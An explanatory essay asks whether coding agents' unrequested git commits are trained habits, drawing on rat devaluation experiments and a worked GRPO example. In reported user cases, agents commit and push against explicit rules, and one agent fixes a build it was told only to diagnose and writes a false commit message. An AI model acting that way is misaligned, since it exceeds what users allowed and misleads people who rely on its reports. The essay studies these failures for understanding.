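# Do coding agents form habits? Trained workflow actions that override current instructions

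## The commit that nobody asked for: what is being asked about coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that works on a code repository in a loop: it issues a command or an edit, reads the result, and repeats until the task is done. Examples are OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the agent in the code editor Cursor. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent changes the files. It also performs routine steps such as running the tests, checking the formatting and committing the change to version control, sometimes after the user has told it not to. In the psychology of animal learning, a habit is an action that a situation triggers because the action was rewarded there before, even if its outcome is no longer valuable. The question is whether some of an agent's workflow steps are habits in that sense, or whether the agent fails to follow instructions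 for more ordinary reasons.

### The loop and the harness

A language model by itself only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how software turns that text into work on a computer. The software combines the user's request and other material into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model then produces either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for an action such as running a shell command. After a tool call, the software runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model. A single turn can contain hundreds of these rounds. Each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, so at round eighty it still includes the user's original request, followed by everything that has happened since.

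Developers call the software around the model the harness. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* defines it as the layer that provides the tools and manages the model's context. According to *Coding agent fundamentals*, a University of Texas lecture from August 2026, the model chooses the next step, the harness checks that step against its policy and passes it on, and the operating system runs it. Nothing changes on disk until the harness acts, so an unwanted commit happens only if the model requests it and the harness allows it.

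The harness also changes how the same model behaves. In an experiment reported in the lecture, the software company LangChain kept the model fixed and rebuilt the harness. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8 to 66.5. The largest contribution came from a rule that made the agent run its checks instead of stopping after rereading its own code. When users report what "Codex" or "Claude Code" did, they are describing a model and a harness together, so it takes some care to tell which is responsible.

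Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can take in at once. When a session nears that limit, the harness compacts it by replacing the long record with a shorter summary. In Claude Code, the summary keeps the user's requests and the key pieces of code, but Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

### Where instructions enter

An in-context instruction is any instruction in the text that the model reads during the task. The user's request is only one of several, and usually comes last. According to Bolin, the prompt in Codex opens with a system message, followed by definitions of the available tools, each with a description of what it does, and then instructions that OpenAI wrote for the particular model. The next parts are a note on file permissions and network access, any standing instructions from the user's own settings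 and project files, a short description of the working directory, and finally the user's request. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant.

Users tend to put their workflow rules in project files. The best-known format is *AGENTS.md*, a plain text file in the repository where a team records build commands, conventions and rules for agents. More than 60,000 open-source projects use it. Claude Code's equivalent is CLAUDE.md. Under the AGENTS.md convention, the file closest to the edited code takes precedence over other files, and an explicit request from the user overrides every file. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* says that the Codex command-line tool inserts each such file as a message with the user role, ahead of the user's own request. Claude Code joins all its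 instruction files together without letting one override another, and Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* says that when two rules contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily.

All of these instructions depend on the model to follow them. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md files as "context, not enforced configuration". A user who wants to prevent an action regardless of what the model decides has to install a hook, a small program that the harness runs before a tool call and that can block the call.

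### Working tree, commit, push

Most programmers track their changes with a program called git. The working tree is the project's files as they currently are on disk, including unfinished edits. A commit records chosen changes in the project's history, with a short message describing them. New commits stay on the developer's machine until a push sends them to a remote, a copy of the repository on a server such as GitHub. A clone of a repository includes its full history, as Simon Willison notes on his weblog, so a pushed commit can soon be on other people's machines too.

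Reviewers often check an agent's work before accepting it by comparing the working tree with the last commit. If the agent has already committed, that comparison shows no changes, and the reviewer has to look through the history instead. This is seldom more than a nuisance, since a local commit is easy to undo. A push is more awkward, because colleagues may already have seen it or built on it. Commits are useful for research because each is a discrete act that leaves a dated record, so experimenters can count them.

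### One instruction, five ways to fail

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug and adds, "do not commit; leave the changes for me to review". The agent reads the code, edits two files and runs the tests, which pass. Then it commits the changes. Several things could have caused this.

- The harness dropped the sentence when it compacted a long session, and the model no longer had the rule to read.
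- The model misread the rule, for instance by taking it to cover only the changes made up to that point.
- Another instruction outranked it, such as a line in the system prompt telling the agent to commit finished work.
- Something else the agent values, such as handing over work that cannot get lost, outweighed the request.
- The rule played no part in the choice, because passing tests at the end of a task set off the commit as a habit.

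These cases look the same from the outside but need different fixes. A lost rule needs a better summary or a place in a file that the harness loads every session. A misread rule needs plainer wording. If a higher-priority instruction overrides the rule, someone has to change that instruction, and often only the vendor can. If the agent weighed the request against something else, the user can give it a reason, for example that the edited files are already backed up. If the action is a habit, wording and reasons would do little, since the action doesn't depend on them. Someone would have to train the model differently or set the harness to block the command.

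A hook can easily block commits, and a user who only wants the commits to stop may not care why the agent makes them. But a hook blocks only the actions that somebody thought to include. If training leaves habits, they could involve any step that regularly accompanied success, including steps that no hook covers.

### What users have reported

In a thread on Cursor's user forum, *Battling the cursor instructions*, a staff member says that unrequested commits and pushes are among the most common and painful complaints the company receives.

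The nearest match to the running example is *Committing and pushing when asked not to*, DaveAWRE's report on a July 2026 build of Cursor running Grok 4.5. DaveAWRE told the agent "Do it and let me review." The agent committed the changes and pushed them to the branch of an existing pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes that colleagues can inspect online. Cursor's staff replied that the sentence was ambiguous, since a user can also review changes in a pull request. DaveAWRE granted the point but had also set a standing rule against committing or pushing without an explicit request. Misreading the sentence might explain why the agent thought it should push the changes for review, but it doesn't explain why the agent broke that rule.

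A second Cursor user ran a workflow of about five phases, each with its own subagent, and the subagents tended to commit despite explicit instructions not to. This happened only when the user started the work from Cursor's web page, never from the editor or the command line. In the thread, *Web UI triggered self hosting agent inconsistency*, Cursor staff explained that agents started from the web page run on an isolated cloud machine and have to push a branch to return their results, so their system prompt encourages committing and pushing. The user's rule conflicted with a higher-ranking one, which is enough to explain the commits without supposing a habit.

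The third case is harder to classify. Cockayne (2026), in *The commit message was the whole instrument panel*, asked an agent to find out why an automated build was failing and explicitly told it not to fix the problem. The agent fixed it and committed the result. In the commit message, it claimed to have added a configuration file that was already in the repository. The false message bothered Cockayne far more than the unwanted fix, because developers who leave an agent to work alone rely on such messages to know what it did. The error could perhaps come from a closing step that the agent carries out by routine, but it could also be an ordinary mistake in summarising.

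These stories are illustrations, not evidence of habit. People do not write to a forum about sessions in which the agent left their changes alone, so the complaints do not show how often agents make unrequested commits. The accounts also leave out the full text that the model had read when it committed. Without that text, an outsider can hardly tell whether the rule was no longer in the model's context or was there and the model ignored it.

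### The agent that would not commit

Some users have the opposite problem. The user who started the thread *Battling the cursor instructions* had written a rule telling the agent to commit after every task. The agent kept "forgetting", and apologised when challenged. Cursor's staff replied that a built-in instruction to commit only when explicitly asked was an intentional guardrail. They suggested wording the rule as a standing authorisation.

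An earlier thread, *Cannot instruct agent to auto-commit*, concerns the same failure on a March 2026 build, but there the staff said that the system prompt for local agents contained no restrictions on git. Cursor may have added the guardrail between the two versions. The staff also suggested that, if the agent had told the user about a system rule against committing, it had made the rule up. They later withdrew the word "hallucination" and said instead that the model may treat a user's saved rules as less trustworthy than a direct request. An agent's stated reason for breaking a rule is thus weak evidence of the actual reason.

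Vendors have given their coding agents opposite instructions about commits. The system message published in OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), for an agent that ran in the cloud, told the model to commit its changes and leave the working tree clean. Tech Dev Notes' *gpt_5_1_prompt.md* reproduces a prompt for the command-line version of Codex that forbids commits unless the user explicitly requests them. Claude Code has a similar rule. *Claude Code Default Git Instructions* (david-crespo, 2026) reproduces wording that a user extracted from the software, in which Anthropic warns the model in capitals never to commit unasked, "otherwise the user will feel that you are being too proactive". Models also differ, and according to OpenAI's *Prompt guidance*, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intention is unclear.

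An unwanted commit therefore has to be interpreted in light of the vendor's instructions. The 2025 cloud version of Codex follows its system message when it commits, whereas the same commit in Claude Code violates both the vendor's standing rule and the user's request, which makes it more puzzling. Ordinary use also seldom reveals an agent's default, meaning what it does when no instruction addresses committing, because the vendor's prompt nearly always addresses it. An experimenter who wanted to see the default would start with the Claude Code setting that removes the built-in git instructions.

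### Where a tendency to commit could come from

Developers train these models in stages. A model first learns to continue ordinary text and code, and then to imitate worked examples of good answers and good agent sessions. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, an automatic check such as a test suite scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A tendency to commit at the end of a task could enter at any of these stages, but a habit in the psychologists' sense requires a history of reward, which points to the last one. OpenAI trained codex-1, the model behind the 2025 cloud product, by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, partly so that it would follow instructions precisely. The model's system message also contains the line "Only committed code will be evaluated." OpenAI did not state in the announcement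 whether the same condition held during training. If it did, every attempt that earned a reward for changing code included a commit.

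## How animal experiments tell a habit from a goal-directed action

A rewarded action can be either goal-directed or a habit. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may press because it expects the food and wants it, which makes the action goal-directed, or because the sight of the lever triggers a movement that was rewarded there before, which makes it a habit. The rat looks the same in both cases, and for much of the twentieth century psychologists argued over the two explanations without an experiment that could decide between them. They eventually settled on outcome devaluation, in which researchers make the food worthless to the rat after training and then test whether the rat still presses.

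### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats two kinds of food. The rats earned one by pressing a lever and received the other regardless of what they did. In the first experiment the foods came on separate days, and in the second they alternated within each session. As Perez and Dickinson (2019) describe in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, the experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until they refused to eat it. They then returned the lever, but pressing it no longer delivered anything.

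Rats in the experimental group were made averse to the food they had earned by pressing the lever, and rats in the control group to the free food. In both experiments, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

The control group was needed because illness might make any rat sluggish or put it off the chamber where it had eaten. The control rats had also been ill and had come to dislike a food from the same chamber, and follow-up tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The groups differed only in which food they had come to dislike, so the rats must have known which food the lever produced, and their pressing depended on that knowledge. Many later experiments use a single food and a simpler control, in which one group gets the food and the illness together and the other gets them on separate days (Bouton, 2021, *Context, attention, and the switch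 between habit and goal-direction in behavior*).

### Why the test delivers no food

Edward Thorndike's law of effect, from 1911, is an early account of habit that researchers still draw on. It holds that a reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response, and that the animal keeps no record of what the reward was. An animal that learned this way could not adjust its lever pressing after finding out that the food had changed, because nothing connects the food to the lever. But it could still learn from new experience. If spoiled pellets dropped into the tray during the test, even a purely habitual rat would soon press less. Experimenters therefore withhold the food during the test, so that any difference between the groups comes from what the rats already knew.

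The drawback is that all the rats slow down, since pressing no longer produces a reward. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that the gap between the groups is often widest early in the test and shrinks as pressing declines. A researcher who counts presses over a long test is therefore more likely to find no difference, and to report a habit, than one who counts only the first few minutes.

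A rat may also keep pressing because it has not fully learned that the outcome has lost its value. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two different actions, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Half the rats received a nausea-inducing injection straight after drinking the solution. The others received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the first group performed the second action less often than the other group but the first action just as often. The first action was therefore a habit by the usual criterion. In a follow-up experiment, however, rats that tasted the sugar again between the illness and the test also performed the first action less. Apparently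 they had to taste the sugar to learn that it was now unpleasant before the change could affect the first action. An experimenter who sees an action persist therefore has to check that the animal has learned the outcome's new value.

### Food that comes anyway

Contingency degradation, the second standard test, leaves the food as attractive as ever and removes the reason to work for it. Perez and Dickinson describe a 1998 experiment by Balleine and Dickinson in which a press had a probability of 0.05 of producing food. The experimenters then began to deliver food with the same probability in every second without a press. A simple measure of what pressing achieves is the difference between the two probabilities:

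P(food | press) − P(food | no press) = 0.05 − 0.05 = 0

Pressing now gains the rat nothing, so a goal-directed rat should press less. But a rat that gets a lot of free food also spends a lot of time eating, which leaves less time to press. To control for this, the experimenters gave other rats free food of a different kind from the food they earned by pressing. These rats were just as busy eating, but pressing still controlled whether they got the earned food, so the difference for that food remained 0.05. They pressed more than the rats whose free food was the same as their earned food. If pressing had been a habit, the kind of free food should not have affected how much the rats pressed.

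Experimenters can also run this test within a single animal. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats learned two actions that earned different pellets, and the experimenters gave only one kind away for free. The rats no longer needed the action that earned those pellets, and the other action served as the control. According to Watson and colleagues, researchers regard insensitivity to both tests as the mark of a habit, but in practice most rely on devaluation alone.

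### What long training does

Many people believe that practice turns deliberate actions into habits. Adams tested this in 1982 by letting some rats earn 100 food rewards and others 500, one for each lever press. He then made half of each group averse to the food and let all the rats press the lever without receiving any. The averse rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less than their controls, but those that had earned 500 pressed as much as theirs. These rats did press less once pressing delivered the food again, which showed that they had acquired the aversion even though it had not reduced their pressing in the earlier test.

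The number of days over which the rats were trained also mattered. In a further experiment, Adams made rats press about 500 times for only 100 rewards. Rats trained over two days remained sensitive to the value of the food, but rats trained over ten days did not. The reward schedule matters too. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing food, so a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as much. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing beyond a certain speed produces no extra food. In 1983, Dickinson and colleagues matched the chance of reward per press on the two schedules and found that devaluation reduced pressing only in rats trained on the ratio schedule.

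Perez and Dickinson explain these results with two processes that add together. A goal-directed strength, *g*, depends on how closely the animal's recent rate of pressing has gone with its rate of reward. A habit strength, *h*, grows when reward follows the response. The probability of pressing rises with

*I* × *g* + *h*

where *I* is 1 if the animal wants the food and 0 if it does not. Devaluation wipes out the first term and leaves the second, so the drop in pressing reflects *g* and the pressing that remains reflects *h*. Long training makes an animal press at a steady rate. With little variation in its pressing, it no longer experiences much connection between effort and reward, and *g* declines. On this account a single action can be partly goal-directed and partly habitual.

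The model also explains why choice protects against habit. After twenty sessions, rats that Kosaki and Dickinson had trained on two levers earning different foods still responded to devaluation, but rats trained on one lever did not. According to the model, this is because an animal that moves between levers keeps seeing one kind of food stop and the other start.

Other results fit less easily. Bouton's group rewarded rats for pressing only while a tone was on, and the rats were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. Without the tone, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to produce a habit. Habits did form when rats could earn at least one reward during every tone, instead of during about half of them. Bouton proposes that animals stop attending to what they do when the reward becomes fully predictable. He also argues that habit doesn't erase goal-directed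 control, because surprising rewards or a change of surroundings can bring that control back.

One part of a task can become habitual while other parts remain goal-directed. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, mice with long training kept pressing a lever for a devalued reward, but how often they checked the food tray and licked still depended on the reward's value. Researchers therefore have to test each step of a routine separately.

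### Stored values and worked-out values

Psychologists have used two ways of choosing an action from reinforcement learning theory, model-free and model-based, as models of habit and goal-directed control. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) defines both. A model-based agent keeps an internal model of which state each action leads to and how much reward each state holds, and it uses the model to work out an action's value when it has to choose. A model-free agent instead stores an estimate of future reward for each action in each situation and adjusts that estimate after each experience. Looking up a stored estimate is faster and takes less computation than working through a model, but a model-based agent adapts more readily when something changes.

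Suppose a rat in front of a lever can either press, which always brings a pellet worth 1, or groom itself, which is worth 0.2. A model-free rat that starts with a value of 0 for pressing might close half the gap between its estimate and the reward each time:

new value = old value + 0.5 × (reward − old value)

For a model-free rat, the value of pressing rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and after enough training it is almost 1. A model-based rat stores the probability that pressing brings a pellet, which is 1, and the value of a pellet, which is also 1. It multiplies them and gets a value of 1 for pressing, so both rats press.

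The experimenter then spoils the pellets away from the lever, so a pellet is worth 0. The model-based rat multiplies 1 by 0, finds that pressing is worth less than grooming, and grooms on the first trial of the test. The model-free rat has not pressed since training ended, so its stored value for pressing is still 1, and it presses.

If the test delivers no food, the model-free rat's stored value falls to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and after three presses it too starts grooming. The stored value of a model-free rat in the control group, whose pellets are still good, falls in the same way. The two rats press equally often, and the experimenter correctly concludes that their pressing ignores the value of the food. If the test had delivered pellets, the control rat's value would have stayed at 1 while the other rat's fell, and the experimenter would have wrongly concluded that the other rat pressed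 less because it foresaw the outcome, when it was only following its stored value.

### Repetition without value

There are reasons to doubt that habits depend on stored values. A model-free rat still acts on an estimate of reward, even if the estimate is out of date. Kevin Miller and his colleagues, whose work Watson and colleagues review, have proposed that model-free and model-based calculations both belong to goal-directed control, and that habits come from repetition alone. On their account, an action grows more likely in a situation because the animal has often performed it there, and reward matters only because it gets the animal to repeat the action.

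In the rat example, three presses without food cut the stored value of pressing from 1 to 0.125. But they don't weaken a habit that forms through repetition, and if anything they strengthen it. Something else has to stop the rat, and in Miller's model that is an arbitrator, which shifts control between the habit and the goal-directed system.

Some human data support the same conclusion. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) cites two studies in which people's estimated reliance on model-free learning in a separate decision task was unrelated to how they responded to devaluation. A later experiment, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, even found that model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour, though this came from an exploratory analysis. However, Watson and colleagues note that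 the value-free account has no direct experimental support so far. Adams's finding that rats remained goal-directed after 500 presses packed into two days is also hard to reconcile with any version of the account in which only the number of presses matters. The arbitrator could perhaps explain this result, but the account is hard to test if its arbitrator can explain both the presence and the absence of a habit.

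### A shortcut that passes the test

An agent can stop an action when its outcome loses value without having thought through the consequences. For example, an agent that uses the successor representation stores, for each situation, a forecast of which states it will visit and how often, with later visits counting for less. It stores the value of each state separately. To value an action, it multiplies the forecast for each state by that state's value and adds up the results.

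In the rat example, the stored forecast is that pressing leads to one pellet. When the pellet's worth drops to 0, the product of forecast and worth also drops to 0, and the rat stops pressing at once. It passes the devaluation test without simulating anything, because it calculated the forecast during training and looks it up during the test.

A successor representation is weak when the route to the outcome changes. Suppose that pressing a lever opens a door to a food tray, and the experimenter empties the tray. The rat is then placed at the tray and finds it empty, without touching the lever. A model-based rat can combine this with its knowledge that pressing leads to the tray, and stop pressing. A rat with a successor representation still predicts that pressing leads to a pellet, and it has to go through the sequence again before that prediction changes. Ordinary contingency degradation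 doesn't separate the two cleanly, because the animal experiences the new arrangement over many sessions and a stored prediction has time to update. Devaluation therefore shows that an action depends on the current value of its outcome, but not how the agent works out that value.

### Five attempts to give people habits

Most of the evidence that long training creates habits comes from rats and mice. By 2018 only one experiment, published by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009, had shown the effect in people. Its 31 participants pressed keys for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for the unwanted snack more than those who had trained for one day.

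De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce the same effect, twice by repeating Tricomi's procedure. They devalued outcomes by disconnecting the electrodes on one wrist, removing one earpiece, declaring some coins worthless, or letting people eat their fill of a snack. The last column of the table gives a Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit the hypothesis that longer training doesn't change the effect of devaluation than the hypothesis that it does.

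| Task | People | Shorter and longer training | Bayes factor for no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.77 |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.71 |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | 4.04 |
| Press a key for snacks (New York) | 64 | 1,897 or 8,642 presses on average | 3.96 |
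| Press a key for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | 2,105 or 11,407 presses on average | 3.71 |

The first two results are close to 1, so they are weak evidence either way. The other three are moderate evidence that the extra training made no difference. In all five experiments, people responded less for the devalued outcome. In the shock task, for instance, responses for the disconnected wrist fell by 74% on average, while those for the live one fell by only 2%. Some people kept responding for outcomes they no longer wanted, especially in the snack experiments, but longer training did not make this more common. In Amsterdam, participants who trained for three days were more likely to say that they had pressed without having to remember to, but they did not press more for the unwanted snack.

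De Wit and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the failures. A few days may be too short to form a habit, since people in one diary study took 66 days on average. Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made it harder for them to think about what they were doing. Participants in the new experiments were also told every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more food, whereas Tricomi's three-day group heard this only on the first day.

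Later studies have had more success producing habits in people. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, participants trained through a game on their phones, and those who trained longer became less sensitive to devaluation. But the more engaged players, who got more training and more rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour, although the researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one version and about 30% in another. Overtraining can produce habits in people, but the effect seems to depend heavily on whether they are paying attention to what they are doing.

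### Strong habit or weak control

An action that survives devaluation could come from a strong habit or a goal-directed system too weak to stop it. This dispute matters most in psychiatry. Claire Gillan, one of de Wit's co-authors, had earlier used the shock task with patients who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. After three trials per signal, the patients did as well as healthy volunteers. After thirty more, they pressed more often than the volunteers to prevent a shock that could no longer come. This seemed to suggest that patients form habits faster.

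Given the five failures, de Wit and colleagues favour another explanation, that extra training may have strengthened the habit in everyone, but the healthy volunteers could override it and the patients could not. In another task, patients' failures were associated with poor knowledge of which response led to which outcome, but not with how well they knew which response belonged to which signal. Brain scans also showed unusual activity in the caudate, a region linked to goal-directed control, but no difference in the putamen, a region linked to habit. This pattern does not hold for every condition, since some evidence links habit circuits to Tourette syndrome and alcohol dependence.

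Experimenters can intervene directly in rodents' brains, and Watson and colleagues review experiments that did so in two parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Goal-directed animals behave as if by habit when the inner part stops working, and habitual animals respond to the value of the food again when the outer part does. These results are good evidence that there are two systems and that damage to one can look like strength in the other.

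Watson and colleagues add that an animal may ignore devaluation for reasons that involve neither the habit system nor the goal-directed one. It may be confused, may never have learned what the action produces, or may be trying things out because the usual reward has stopped. Similarly, a coding agent that commits without knowing what the commit is for would fail the test. The evidence for habit is also usually the absence of a difference, and a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real difference.

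A group average can also hide individuals' habits. In a 2021 study by Pool and colleagues, about two thirds of the participants responded almost equally for food they still wanted and food they no longer wanted. The remaining third responded so much more for the wanted food that the group average looked goal-directed.

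## How reinforcement learning could fix a workflow step in place

Rats form habits under some kinds of training and not others, so whether a coding agent could form one depends on how it learns. The most relevant stage is the last one, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when an automatic check does the scoring. This stage often uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. In its usual form, each attempt receives a single score at the end, and the algorithm uses that score to adjust how likely the agent is to repeat each action it took, including routine steps such as committing code.

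### One update, step by step

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes GRPO as comparing several answers to the same question. For a coding agent, each answer is a whole attempt at the task, with its own searches, edits and test runs. The attempts differ because the model chooses every token (a word or part of a word) partly at random.

The grader gives each attempt *i* a reward *r*ᵢ, for instance 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any of them fails. The algorithm then works out how much better or worse the attempt did than the rest of its group. This number is the attempt's advantage:

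*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, use a plain version of GRPO, in which the change is proportional to

the sum, over all attempts *i* and all their tokens *t*, of *A*ᵢ × ∇ log π(token *t* | everything before it)

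Here π is the probability the model gave to the token, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability fastest. A positive advantage pushes up the probability of every token of the attempt in the same situation, and a negative one pushes it down. The sum leaves out text the tools returned, because the model did not write it.

The formula does not identify which step earned the reward. For an agent that searches repositories, the pseudocode in *One Tool Is Enough* (2025) computes one advantage per attempt and assigns it to every action in that attempt, so a decisive edit and a pointless file listing get the same credit. The formula also does not predict what an action leads to, so the method is model-free in the sense introduced for rats.

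Other versions mostly differ in how far they move the model in each update. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives the usual objective, in which changing a token's probability brings no further gain once it has moved a set fraction from its old value. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SKYRL-AGENT*, skip the division by the standard deviation and compare each attempt's score with the average score of the others. In all these versions, an attempt counts as good only relative to other attempts at the same task.

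### Eight attempts at one bug

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at fixing a bug, and the grader tests only committed code. Six attempts end in a commit, and four of those pass. The two attempts that leave their changes uncommitted fail, even if their fixes were good.

| Attempts | Committed | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | Tests pass | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Yes | Tests fail | 0 | −1 |
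| 2 | No | Nothing to test | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 4/8 = 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and each advantage is either +1 or −1. The attempts that committed have an average advantage of (4 − 2)/6 = +1/3, and the others average −1.

To see what this does to the agent's behaviour, treat the end of the task as a single choice and let *p* = 0.75 be the probability of committing. This probability depends on an underlying score *z*, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), so *z* starts at about 1.10. An attempt with advantage *A* moves *z* by *A* × (1 − *p*) if it committed and by −*A* × *p* if it did not. The average push over the group is

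(4 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.75) / 8 = +0.25

With a step size of 1, *z* rises to 1.35 and the probability of committing rises from 75% to 79%. Real steps are much smaller, but training takes many of them.

The same push can be written in another way:

*p*(1 − *p*) × [P(pass | commit) − P(pass | no commit)] / (standard deviation) = 0.1875 × (2/3 − 0) / 0.5 = 0.25

In contingency degradation, experimenters reduce the difference in brackets to zero. GRPO therefore responds during training to whether a step affects success. If the agent commits in all eight attempts and half of them pass, the four increases in the probability of committing cancel the four decreases. Reinforcement learning thus does not always strengthen a step that happens to accompany success.

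This cancellation holds only on average, though, and chance can favour one option in a small group. A closing step can also correlate with success without causing it, because an attempt that runs out of turns usually fails and never reaches its closing step. Cao and colleagues leave such attempts out of the update. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) keep them in *LEGO-RL* and count their test results, which favours attempts that reach an ending.

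The factor *p*(1 − *p*) matters later in training because it falls from 0.19 when the agent commits three times in four to about 0.01 when it commits 99 times in 100. Once the agent commits in all eight attempts, the group contains no comparison between committing and not committing, so it neither strengthens nor weakens the tendency. A group is useless for training if all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, since every advantage is then zero. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the share of such groups rose from 44.7% in the first pass through the tasks to 51.4% in the last.

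### When no task forbids the step

A user's rule against committing can be added to the example. Suppose the score for committing has two parts,

*z* = *a* + *b* × *F*

where *F* is 1 if the instructions forbid a commit and 0 if they do not. The number *a* is the agent's general tendency to commit, and *b* is how strongly a prohibition counts against it. Let *a* start at 1.1 and *b* at −3, perhaps because the model had earlier training in following instructions. The agent then commits 75% of the time when no rule forbids it and 13% of the time when one does.

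The update to *b* equals the update to *z* multiplied by *F*. If no training task forbids committing, *F* is always 0, so *b* never changes and only *a* grows. When *a* reaches 4, the agent commits in 98% of ordinary sessions and in 73% of sessions where the user has forbidden it. The prohibition has as much weight as before, since *b* is still −3, but the general tendency to commit now outweighs it.

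Reward cannot separate "commit" from "commit unless told not to" when both earn the same score on every training task. The obvious fix is to train on tasks whose instructions vary. A real network also has no separate parameters for *a* and *b*. The same weights serve many purposes, so training that raises one could strengthen or weaken the other, and only measurement can show which.

Psychologists define a habit by whether an action depends on the value of its outcome, not by whether it obeys a rule, so an agent with a large *a* does not necessarily have a habit in their sense. The same argument covers their sense if we let *F* be 1 when a commit would be useless, for instance because the user is about to delete the repository. If commits are useful in every training task, reward does not train the agent to hold back useless ones.

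### Whether the grader needs a commit

The example depends on the two uncommitted attempts failing because the grader never collects their work. Most published training set-ups grade differently. The grader in *Li²SAO* (2026) starts a fresh container, resets the repository to its starting commit, applies the agent's patch (a file listing the changed lines), restores the protected test files and runs the tests. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) also applies a patch and runs tests, and gives partial credit for fixing some of the failures. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the agent explicitly submits its edits, each time as a patch for a fresh copy of the project.

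Other graders run tests on the final state of the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent worked, rather than on a patch. Du and colleagues grade this way, as do Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. Changed files count in these tests whether or not the agent has committed them.

If the grader scores a patch, the effect of committing depends on how the software produces that patch. Comparing the agent's files with the starting commit captures both committed and uncommitted changes, so committing makes no difference. Comparing them with the latest commit produces an empty patch if the agent has just committed everything, so training with that grader would teach the agent not to commit.

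The best evidence that a grader requires commits is still indirect. It is the line about committed code in OpenAI's system message for codex-1. Some tasks also ask for git work directly. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) describes one in which a user has lost some changes to a personal website and wants them merged into the main branch. The agent stages and commits the recovered changes, but the commit is part of what the user requested.

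Reward is therefore a doubtful explanation for unwanted commits by a model trained in one of the open set-ups, and imitation is a more likely one. Yang and colleagues trained their model on 125,000 examples of agents working on software tasks before any reinforcement learning. A model trained on such examples also learns to copy any commits they contain, useful or not. Reward more plausibly explains steps that help under every grader, such as running the tests, or that a particular grader requires, such as submitting.

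### What agents did more often after training

Du and colleagues, at Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, measured how an agent's routine changed during training. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,699 repository tasks, with eight attempts per task and three passes through the set. The reward was 1 if the final tests passed and 0 otherwise. They ran the training separately in three harnesses. In one, OpenHands, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, rose from 64.0% to 70.4%. They then used a fixed script to count workflow steps in 420 attempts from the start of that run and 420 from the end.

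| Behaviour | Beginning | End |
|---|---|---|
| Rereads a file it has edited | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Runs the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| Ends with an explicit finish | 88.3% | 91.9% |
| Reproduces the failure before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Files examined before the first edit | 3.45 | 6.92 |

The grader gave no reward for rereading a file, yet by the end of training the agent did it in almost every attempt. Rewarding the final result can evidently make an optional step nearly universal. Rereading may well have helped by catching mistakes, and the agent was never told to stop, so the counts don't show whether it would have kept rereading when doing so wasn't useful.

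With the longer routine, the average attempt also grew from 46.6 to 83.1 rounds and from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens. On the 500 benchmark tasks, the share of attempts that used up their budget repeating a pattern without progress rose from 1.6% to 5.4%, or from about 8 tasks to 27. This looks like rigidity, although the script identified these failures by the repetition itself and is less reliable for them than for other kinds of failure. The agent recovered from errors about as often as before. Among attempts in which a command failed, 66.8% eventually solved the task, up from 63.9%.

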